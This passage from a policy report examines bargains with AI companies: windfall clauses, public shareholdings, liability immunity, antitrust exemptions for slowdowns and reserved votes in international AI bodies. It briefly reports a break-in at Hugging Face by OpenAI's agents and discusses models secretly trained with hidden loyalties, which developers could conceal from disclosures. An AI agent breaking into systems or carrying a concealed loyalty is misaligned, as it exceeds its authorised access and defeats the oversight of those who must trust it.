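The donation totals 0.209 percent of world product, or a little over 10 percent of the company's profits. If world product were $120 trillion, the company would earn $2.4 trillion and donate about $251 billion, roughly $31 for each person alive.

No company is close to that. Payments would start at $120 billion in annual profit, so Anthropic would owe nothing even if its entire annualized revenue of $81 billion were profit. Alphabet, which earned well over $130 billion before tax in 2025, would owe a few hundred million dollars at most.

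A company that donated at these rates could also remain dominant. If its profits equaled half of world product, it would donate about 44 percent of them and keep 28 percent of world product, a larger share than the United States produces now. A company could also gain power long before it made such profits, for example by using its best model for its own research instead of selling access to it.

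### Signing and enforcing the promise

The promise costs little only while a windfall seems unlikely. *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), gives the example of a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments by 10 percent a year, they put the cost of the promise in 2019 at about $650 million, although their stated inputs imply nearer $1 billion. If the company instead had a 20 percent chance of owing the same payments starting in ten years, the promise would cost it about $414 billion today. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want companies to sign early.

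No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. The closest example was OpenAI's old profit cap, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. OpenAI renegotiated this limit in its 2025 restructuring, when large profits had begun to look realistic, dropping the cap and giving its nonprofit ordinary shares instead.

A signed clause would probably be enforceable under American law. The body that distributed the money could promise something in return, which would make the clause an ordinary contract, and American courts often enforce charitable pledges even without a return promise. Shareholders might sue to stop the payments, since Delaware courts require corporate gifts to be reasonable. As one guide, the courts use the tax rule that lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of its taxable income. A company with profits equal to 2 percent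 of world economic output would owe slightly more than that under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked modest then and later earned him more than $5 billion.

Some kinds of evasion are easy to prevent. The clause can cover subsidiaries, so a company could not avoid it by moving profits to one. It also cannot legally pay dividends out of money it owes to others. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit.

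A windfall clause is harder to apply to a company that never reports a profit. The company could spend everything it earned on research and grow more powerful each year without owing anything. Accounting rules also let a company report a loss while taking in more cash than it spends, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest tying payments to market value instead, because shareholders would object if managers tried to push it down. But then a company might owe money in a year when it had earned none. Staff could also leave to found a new company that hadn't signed the clause, much as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

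The deeper problem is that a company would owe large sums only after becoming one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might then win every lawsuit, or bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues would give the distributors a stake in the company, make the company pay their legal costs, and let them use any AI that could help the company in court, though the company might still control the model that the distributors' lawyers relied on.

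### The American proposals of 2026

A public shareholding takes effect immediately rather than after a windfall. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes a policy paper that OpenAI published in April. Its proposed Public Wealth Fund would invest in a range of long-term assets and give every American, including those who own no stocks, a share of the growth from AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* says that Sam Altman had pitched the idea to the Trump administration in 2025 and that OpenAI might donate shares to start the fund.

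President Trump liked the idea. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in AI, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Later that month he said a public stake "would make 'em rich" (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

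Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking far more in a bill he introduced on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, equal to half the equity of every company with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the resulting fund would hold about $7 trillion and pay each American more than $1,000 a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money would go to housing and other public needs.

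Sanders also wants the public to have control. He argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. Before he introduced the bill, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported that the government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other shareholders. With half the votes, the public could block decisions but would need someone else's support to pass any.

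The board seats may matter more than the shares. At Anthropic, taking half of the Class A shares would give the public just under 25 percent of general votes, because the founders hold a special class of shares. The public would get half of all the votes only if the tax also took half of that class.

Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check* describes a seven-member commission that would manage the fund and could block company decisions it considered harmful to the public. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, so the veto, though real, could give a president with a friendly Senate great influence over every leading AI company at once. The bill has almost no chance of passing.

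In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. The news outlet SAN says Altman wants Google, Meta and Anthropic to contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. He is not reported to have made OpenAI's gift conditional on theirs. According to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, the administration had not discussed a stake with Anthropic, and any deal would probably need an act of Congress. By early December, these discussions did not appear to have led to an American public stake in any frontier developer.

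### What the stakes would be worth

OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, so a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 342 million US residents. The table compares this with a matching gift from Anthropic and with Sanders's plan. The last column assumes the fund pays out 5 percent of its value a year, as Sanders proposes.

| Public stake | Total value | Value per US resident | Yearly payment per resident |
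|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $219 | $11 |
| Half of the large AI companies | $7 trillion | about $20,500 | $1,023 |

The fund might struggle to make these payments. A company that spends its earnings on data centres may pay no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares. If share prices stayed flat, selling 5 percent of its holdings every year would halve them in about 14 years. Under Sanders's plan, the public would also lose votes with each sale, so a fund meant to keep control should pay out only what it earns.

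### Intel and US Steel

The US government has recently acquired a large stake in one company and a veto in another. In August 2025 it agreed to buy nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which made it the largest shareholder. Intel said the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. The government can buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. Artvoice put the original stake's value at $67 billion in July 2026.

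The US government holds a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries vetoes but no claim on profits. It obtained the share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. US Steel needs the president's consent to close certain plants, move jobs abroad or move its headquarters out of the country. In September 2025, it planned to stop sending steel to its plant in Granite City, Illinois, for processing. It reportedly dropped the plan after Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share.

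| | Intel | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the equity | Nearly 10% | None |
| Cash-flow right | Yes | No |
| Board seat | No | Yes, one director |
| Veto | No | Yes, over listed decisions |

Taxpayers made far more money from Intel, but the golden share in US Steel gave the government more control. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the release of its most capable models. The government would need something to trade for it, as it had when Nippon Steel needed its approval, and the president would hold the veto rather than the public. The one reported use of the veto at US Steel protected jobs in a particular town, which suggests that a president may use a veto for whatever is politically useful.

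### Open Global Investment

An American fund would leave out everyone who lives elsewhere. Bostrom proposes Open Global Investment, in which one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. One version caps any single country's stake at a level such as 20 percent. Shares with extra votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI. The host government could still block products or halt development for safety reasons, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it.

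Several features would support that promise. Influential people in many countries would own shares, giving them a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. Treaties could protect investors, and some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host country broke the promise. The bargain offers a guarantee of wealth in exchange for wider ownership, and it relies on existing property law instead of a new international body.

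The same protections could make the company harder to control. An investor who would lose money from nationalisation would also lose money from a long safety pause, and might lobby against both.

Bostrom argues that this model would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He puts the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), at about 0.96 for a state project in which all Americans had equal stakes and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide shareholding. But fewer people could control the project under worldwide shareholding. A majority of Americans would make up about 2.1 percent of humanity, while the richest 1 percent or so could hold most of the shareholder votes, since they own almost half of all wealth and probably a larger fraction of the shares. Shareholding would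 spread influence across more countries, but an average person in a poor country would have almost none under either model.

Part of this model already exists in Singapore and Abu Dhabi, whose investment funds hold stakes in Anthropic but cannot outvote its founders. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC invested more than $4.5 billion, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the November offering price, according to UA.News' *Сінгапурський фонд GIC має намір зберегти інвестиції в ШІ-компанію Anthropic*. That is a paper gain of about $1,700 for each person living in Singapore, many times what OpenAI's gift would be worth to each American. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that Abu Dhabi's investment firm MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic and has also invested in OpenAI and xAI.

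Bostrom hopes that owning part of a rival's company would also make countries less desperate to win an AI race. The RAND example in the previous section allows a rough test. If each country owned 20 percent of the other's AI industry, the difference between winning and losing would shrink from 80 to 48. A country would still be better off racing against a cautious rival, because it would gain 14.4, more than the small danger of 10. Each country would need to own about 29 percent of the other's industry to remove that advantage. This calculation treats all the gains from winning as profits, but a government may care more about military power, which shareholders do not receive.

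### Would a government shareholder regulate less?

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the possibility of regulatory conflicts. A government that owns part of a company loses money when its rules reduce the company's profits. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. Artvoice reads the 5 percent offer as a request for a partner instead of a regulator.

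A small stake would add little to the government's existing financial conflict of interest. The federal government taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so a safety rule that cost a profitable company $100 billion would cost the government $21 billion even if it owned no shares. It would lose about $25 billion if it owned 5 percent of the company and about $60 billion if it owned half. Sanders's plan would therefore create a far bigger conflict than Altman's, although it would also give the public more power to act against its financial interest.

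Evidence from public utilities suggests the worry is reasonable. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned American power plants, hospitals and water systems broke environmental laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise the public facilities. Governments own those facilities outright, and local taxpayers bear the fines, so a 5 percent stake would probably have a weaker effect.

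Dividends to citizens could discourage a pause in AI development more than the government's own financial interest would. In 1999 Alaska held an advisory vote on using some of its oil fund's earnings to pay for public services, and 83 percent of voters said no. Americans who received a yearly cheque from AI companies might likewise oppose a pause that would reduce it.

How the government holds its shares would also affect its impartiality. If it owned shares only in OpenAI, it would have a reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic when awarding contracts or approving models. Equal stakes in every American developer, as Altman proposes, would remove that reason but still encourage the government to protect them all from foreign rivals and newcomers. An independent fund with no role in regulation would reduce this conflict of interest, and it could cap its stake in any company at 10 percent, as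 Norway's fund does.

### Money without votes

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a windfall clause distributes profits but not control. To avoid legal problems, they would make any shares paid under the clause nonvoting. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise treats sharing the profits as a separate goal with its own methods. Even a 5 percent stake with ordinary votes would give its holders little control. It could not block anything at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, or at Anthropic, where the founders do.

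Money can still help people gain power indirectly. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that organisations funded by the clause could counter a dominant company's lobbying. A body with $251 billion a year could pay for many lawyers, researchers and campaigns. But it would be cautious about attacking the company that funded it, unless the company could not stop the payments.

Payments could also weaken the public's bargaining position. O'Keefe and colleagues count reduced popular pressure for drastic change as a benefit of payments, but a union or legislature would use that pressure to obtain a veto. In the earlier example, a controller would give up as much as 40 for a deal with a disciplined union, which is more than the 30 he would lose by granting a veto. If he first sent everyone a cheque and the probability of unrest without a deal fell from 0.9 to 0.5, he would give up at most 20, and the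 union could no longer get the veto. People who want both money and a veto should therefore not settle for the money first.

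## Immunity and other legal protections

A ruler who expects to go to prison after giving up power has reason to stay, even if he can keep his wealth. A promise of immunity makes it safer for him to leave. Uruguay's generals agreed in 1984 to hold elections. Two years later, judges summoned officers over abuses under the dictatorship, the army made clear that they would not appear, and parliament passed a law ending the prosecutions. Argentina's generals had much less bargaining power after losing the Falklands War. They granted themselves an amnesty in 1983, but the new Congress annulled it within weeks, and in 1985 a court sentenced the former dictator Jorge Videla to life in prison.

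An amnesty also binds only the country that grants it. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998 at Spain's request, although his own government had decreed an amnesty twenty years earlier. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that after this arrest, leaders responsible for atrocities became much less likely than other leaders to go into exile. Without a safe place to go, they had more reason to hold on to power.

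After apartheid, South Africa let people who had committed political crimes apply for amnesty if they disclosed everything they had done. About 7,000 applied, and most failed. Many police officers came forward after a court convicted one of their colonels, Eugene de Kock, of murder in 1996. Few soldiers did, and another court acquitted Magnus Malan, the former defence minister, that same year. The offer seems to have appealed mainly to people who thought a court might convict them.

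### What AI controllers have to fear

Unlike outgoing dictators, who risk prosecution for what they did in power, AI executives mainly risk lawsuits over accidents, antitrust cases if they agree to slow down together, expropriation, and criminal charges if they ever try to seize power. Most of the bargains on offer concern accidents.

Owners already have some protection against expropriation, even without a promise that they can keep their shares. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. But courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, so the payment requirement might not apply to Senator Sanders's plan to collect half of each large AI company's shares as a tax. Congress could promise compensation by contract. A promise never to take over a company would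 be more dangerous, because the government might need to take one over after a serious accident.

Criminal immunity is a poor thing to offer AI controllers. Past pacts forgave crimes that rulers had already committed, whereas AI controllers have not seized a state. Immunity given now would make trying to do so less risky. Protecting insiders who expose a plot would be more useful. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has spared the first cartel member to confess from prosecution, so every member has to worry that another will confess first. An engineer who had helped to hide a secret loyalty in an AI model could receive the same treatment for revealing it in time.

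This would work only if the prosecutors were not part of the plot. An American president can pardon federal crimes, and a 2024 Supreme Court ruling gave presidents broad immunity for official acts. An executive who helped a president seize power might therefore expect a pardon without bargaining with anyone else.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It would protect developers from civil suits over an AI system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. Lummis argued in a statement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), that this was not "blanket immunity", because professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

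In return, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card describes the system's training data, test results, intended uses and risks. The specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including any "constitution" used in training. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. Outsiders would learn a good deal from these documents, but a company that had trained a secret loyalty into its model would be unlikely to disclose it.

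The protection does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud, but it is otherwise hard to lose. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new flaw. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only where the missing update causes the harm. For example, if a company conceals that its medical model miscalculates doses, a patient whom the model misdiagnoses for an unrelated reason could still be unable to sue. A court might find that a long delay broke the separate duty to maintain the documents continuously, but the bill does not settle the point.

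The bill had no cosponsors and had not advanced since its introduction, according to an April 2026 copy of AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It also does not cover the accidents that matter most for a bargain over power, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which no doctor or lawyer was using at the time.

### California's SB 813

California considered a much broader exchange. The March 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have the state attorney general appoint private certifiers for three years at a time. A developer that wanted a certificate for its model would accept audits and report risks and incidents to the certifier. If the model later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could defeat a lawsuit by showing that the model was certified at the time, unless the claim was for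 intentional misconduct.

A certifier could withdraw a certificate, and the attorney general could dismiss a certifier if a model it had approved caused significant harm. Neither step would help people the model had already injured.

In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), legislative staff objected that the bill provided "near total immunity". In their example, a company notices serious problems with a certified self-driving system but uses it anyway, and a car kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

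Consumer lawyers and technology trade groups opposed the bill. The trade groups disliked its vague standards and the limited role it gave to industry. The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken due care until the victim produced evidence to the contrary. The bill still did not pass that year, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The July 2026 version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) had no liability shield.

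Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can use an audit as evidence that it was careful, though it could probably have done so without the bill. Developers do not have to hire an auditor.

California therefore kept the right to sue but lost the main incentive for companies to accept inspection. Newsom may instead order them to accept it. Days after signing the law, he told officials to speed up its implementation and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Companies would get nothing in return, so this would be regulation rather than a bargain.

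### Federal preemption

Congress can protect developers from state laws as well as from lawsuits, through federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. After the Senate rejected an outright moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill closer to an exchange. Their June 2026 draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis, large frontier developers would hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year and let it see unredacted records and question staff. A federal centre would review the results and could refer problems to the attorney general.

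Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The three-year limit on preemption did not satisfy state legislators either. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a similar limit because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

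In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the act covers only developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. It would bar states from imposing new duties on these developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would change this to "floor preemption", which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

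Floor preemption would still let California and Illinois pass stricter laws, but it would leave Congress with little to trade, because companies want one set of rules and would still face different ones in the strictest states. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they may feel less need to offer anything. But they may still have to bargain with the industry's allies, because they will have 56 senators, fewer than the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill, and President Trump can veto what they pass.

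Preemption is also flawed as a guarantee because it takes a power away from the states and so protects every developer, including one that obstructs its auditors. Congress could fix this by letting state law apply again to any developer that fails or refuses a federal audit.

| Proposal | What developers gain | What they give | If they break the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | Public model card and specification | They lose immunity only for harm that a missing update causes |
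| SB 813, March 2025 | A defence against injury and property claims | Audits and reports to a private certifier | The certifier can withdraw the certificate, which helps only later victims |
| SB 813, as signed | A voluntary audit counts as evidence | Nothing compulsory | They have no immunity to lose |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Three years free of state laws on AI development | Two audits a year with full access | The attorney general can act, but preemption still protects the industry |

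### Permission to slow down together

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Violators can go to prison, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as such an agreement and that existing exemptions, such as the one for research ventures, offer only partial protection.

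Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, says in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption are asking for protection from competitors.

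Other current and former antitrust officials think companies can already cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that allows rivals to share technical information about cyberattacks, but adds that the statement doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI says its safety talks with Anthropic and Google need no waiver. A narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would not cover a slowdown. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempted theft by Chinese companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

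Lawyers disagree about how much protection a slowdown would need. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* quotes David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are lawful because they increase output in the long run. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down instead of common safety procedures. The article also cites the European Commission's fine of about $1 billion against carmakers that agreed not to clean emissions more than the law required. AI companies could similarly use a safety agreement to stop one another from exceeding a weak standard.

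An antitrust exemption may be the best legal protection to bargain with, because the companies have asked for it and only Congress can grant it in full. The Justice Department could promise not to sue, but private plaintiffs still could. As conditions of the exemption, Congress could require that the companies' agreement be public, that outside inspectors check it and that newcomers can join. The Defense Production Act already offers an antitrust defence to companies that follow a voluntary agreement under government supervision. A company that departs from the agreement loses the defence for those actions without a new decision by Congress.

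### A protection that loses its value

Immunity is valuable to the controller only while courts can enforce judgments against it. If a court would award damages of *L* and has a chance *e* of making the controller pay, full immunity is worth roughly *e* × *L*. Suppose the controller would have to accept an inspection regime that costs it 20 in exchange. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Stage | Chance the court can collect | Damages at stake | Value of immunity | Would it accept inspection? |
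|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.9 | 30 | 27 | Yes |
| More capable, but still subject to the law | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Able to resist most judgments | 0.1 | 150 | 15 | No |
| Beyond the reach of courts | 0 | Any amount | 0 | No |

The value of immunity rises at first because more capable AI can cause bigger accidents. A company may therefore want protection most shortly before it stops needing it. As that need fades, the threat to withdraw immunity weakens, so a controller in the third row could expel its inspectors and lose only 15. Outsiders would have to use the middle period to obtain something that does not depend on the threat of a lawsuit.

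If a controller did give up power, a later legislature could repeal its immunity, as Argentina's did, and the controller would no longer be strong enough to resist.

### Is it worth giving up the right to sue?

Liability is one of the few checks on AI companies that do not depend on a regulator. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and would remove a 5 percent chance of an accident for which the company would owe $1 billion. The test would reduce the company's expected damages by $50 million, so the company has a reason to run it even if no official has thought of it. Full immunity would remove that reason, and the certifier would have to think of every such test itself.

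But liability is a poor deterrent to the largest accidents. A company worth $1.5 trillion that caused $5 trillion of damage could not pay for most of it, and victims can sue only after the harm, which inspectors might prevent. Nuclear power offers a precedent for combining limited liability with inspection. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has limited what the American nuclear industry owes after an accident, now to roughly $16 billion. In return, plants need a federal licence, government inspectors work on site, and the regulator can shut a reactor down.

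Congress meant the limit on nuclear liability to last ten years but has repeatedly extended it, most recently until 2065. An expiry date is therefore a weak safeguard if an industry can get it postponed. Victims also need another source of money. Since 1988, a fund financed by a tax on vaccines has paid people injured by certain vaccines, while the law restricts suits against the manufacturers.

The case for trading immunity for inspection alone is weak, because companies have already agreed to inspection without receiving a liability shield. Anthropic let in METR's evaluators, and six companies promised in the White House Accord to hire auditors. The nuclear bargain included the power to shut down a reactor. AI developers should receive a shield only in exchange for at least the power to stop a release, and the shield should end on the day a developer defies an order to stop.

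## Reserved seats and vetoes in governing bodies

A controller can bargain for protection against foreseeable threats such as a tax or a lawsuit, but nobody can list in advance all the decisions a new governing body will make. A reserved role (a guaranteed seat, extra votes or a veto) eases the worry about those decisions by giving the controller a lasting say in them.

Suppose staying outside an international AI body is worth 60 to a controller. Joining is worth 70, but under majority rule there is a 40 percent chance that the other members will adopt a rule that reduces that value by 50. That risk lowers the expected value of joining to 50, so the controller stays out. A veto would remove the risk, and the controller would join.

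A veto makes the controller's membership less valuable to the other members. Suppose the body is worth 10 to them without the controller, 25 with a controller that holds a veto, and 50 with one that doesn't. Granting the veto gains them 15. They cannot get 50, because the controller would not join without protection, but they may be able to get more than 25. The controller would accept any protection that brought the chance of the rule that would harm it below 20 percent, and a few extra votes might be enough.

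### What earlier bodies gave their strongest members

The UN Security Council can order sanctions and military action, and its orders bind every member state. According to Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, procedural decisions need nine of the fifteen votes. All other decisions also need the consent of the five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

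In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, nearly every member had a veto. Japan used its veto in 1931 to stop a resolution condemning its invasion of Manchuria, as James (2024) recounts in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*. The United States never joined, which James attributes to senators' objections to Article X, a standing promise to defend other members' territory. This explanation is better than Van der Merwe and Hadshar's, that Congress rejected the League for lack of a veto, because the League's Covenant did give the United States one. A veto over future votes does not protect a country from duties already in the treaty, so an AI developer would likewise read the founding text as closely as the voting rules.

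By 1945 some kind of veto was hard to avoid. James quotes the judge Richard Goldstone, who thinks four of the five permanent members would have stayed out of the UN without one. The choice of permanent members was less settled. Churchill wanted a second European power among them, and France needed persuading to take the seat. The veto has since done serious harm. Jennifer Trahan, whom James also quotes, blames the veto, or the threat of it, for much of the UN's failure to respond to mass atrocities.

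The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives its leading states seats but no veto. Under its 1957 statute, the outgoing board designated the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member in each region not represented among those five. Every board member has one vote. Most decisions require a simple majority and the budget requires two-thirds, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The nuclear powers could accept having no veto because the agency mostly inspects other countries.

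Other states still disliked the arrangement. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew (2026) records that India's delegate warned in 1956 of a new "colonial situation", and that Egypt wanted countries claiming superiority in atomic energy to prove it. Some negotiators believed they had also informally agreed to give Africa and the Middle East one of three elected seats not assigned to any region. Morocco stood for one in 1957 and lost. The members again failed to elect an African country in 1961 and 1962, and the board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without votes. Africa and the Middle East were not guaranteed elected seats in the statute until a 1963 amendment gave them three. Groups with little leverage in an AI pact should therefore insist that their seats be written into the text.

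Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, weighted votes by how much each member used the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began in 1964 with about 60 percent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without its support. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the US share, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so on these decisions the Europeans could delay the United States but could not stop it if those three voted with it.

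The United States could have built the network alone. It shared control because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and because it needed other countries' permission for ground stations. The 1964 terms were temporary, and the permanent terms of 1973 capped the United States at 40 percent of the votes. Substantive decisions normally required two-thirds of the weighted vote, so 40 percent was still enough to prevent that majority. But a measure also passed if all but three of the governors supported it, whatever their combined share, so the United States now needed at least three other governors to oppose a measure with it.

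The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives votes to private parties. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to the annual conference, and all four vote separately. Employers have a quarter of the votes and a labour treaty needs two-thirds of the votes to pass, so employers alone cannot block one if everyone votes. An adopted treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.

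Employers have had more power where the ILO works by consensus. In 2012 they stopped a committee from reviewing the most serious cases of countries breaking labour treaties, because they disputed whether one of those treaties protects the right to strike. The Governing Body, which can decide by majority, sent the question to the International Court of Justice in 2023 over the employers' objections.

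| Body | Who has special standing | Can one holder block a decision alone? | How the standing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Five named states | Yes | All five must agree |
| IAEA board | States most advanced in atomic technology | No | The board designates them each year |
| Intelsat, 1964 | United States, with over half the votes | Yes | The members had to negotiate new terms |
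| Intelsat, 1973 | United States, with at most 40% | No | Votes followed use, up to the cap |
| ILO conference | Employers and workers, with a quarter of the votes each | No | By amending the constitution |

A reserved seat does not always persuade a powerful country to join. A 1994 agreement guaranteed the country with the largest economy, the United States, a seat on the council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, but the US Senate has never approved the treaty. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out because the other members refused weighted voting.

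### Who would vote in an AI body

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block such a decision.

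Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving other countries influence over a few decisions, and that the United States is more likely to accept this than to share control more generally.

Companies would build the AI under contract and could buy shares, but they would have no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 percent of shares set aside for later investors, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent, and could reach two-thirds alone. Only the separate count of founders would then restrain it. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves that count out, and a final version would need to include it.

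The choice of founders is also questionable. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. But Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC, so the plan denies a founder's vote to one of the few places with real leverage over the United States.

Other proposals would mainly subject companies to inspection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and verify that everyone complies. The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025) calls on the UN General Assembly to agree on a certification system for AGI and to study a possible UN agency. The Assembly gives every country one vote, so the leading AI states would have no special standing there and less reason to accept its decisions.

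| Proposal | Leading states | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | United States has 52% of votes, and the founders have a joint check | Build under contract and own shares, but do not vote |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China lead | Face training limits and verification |
| The Millennium Project | One vote each in the General Assembly | Submit systems for certification |

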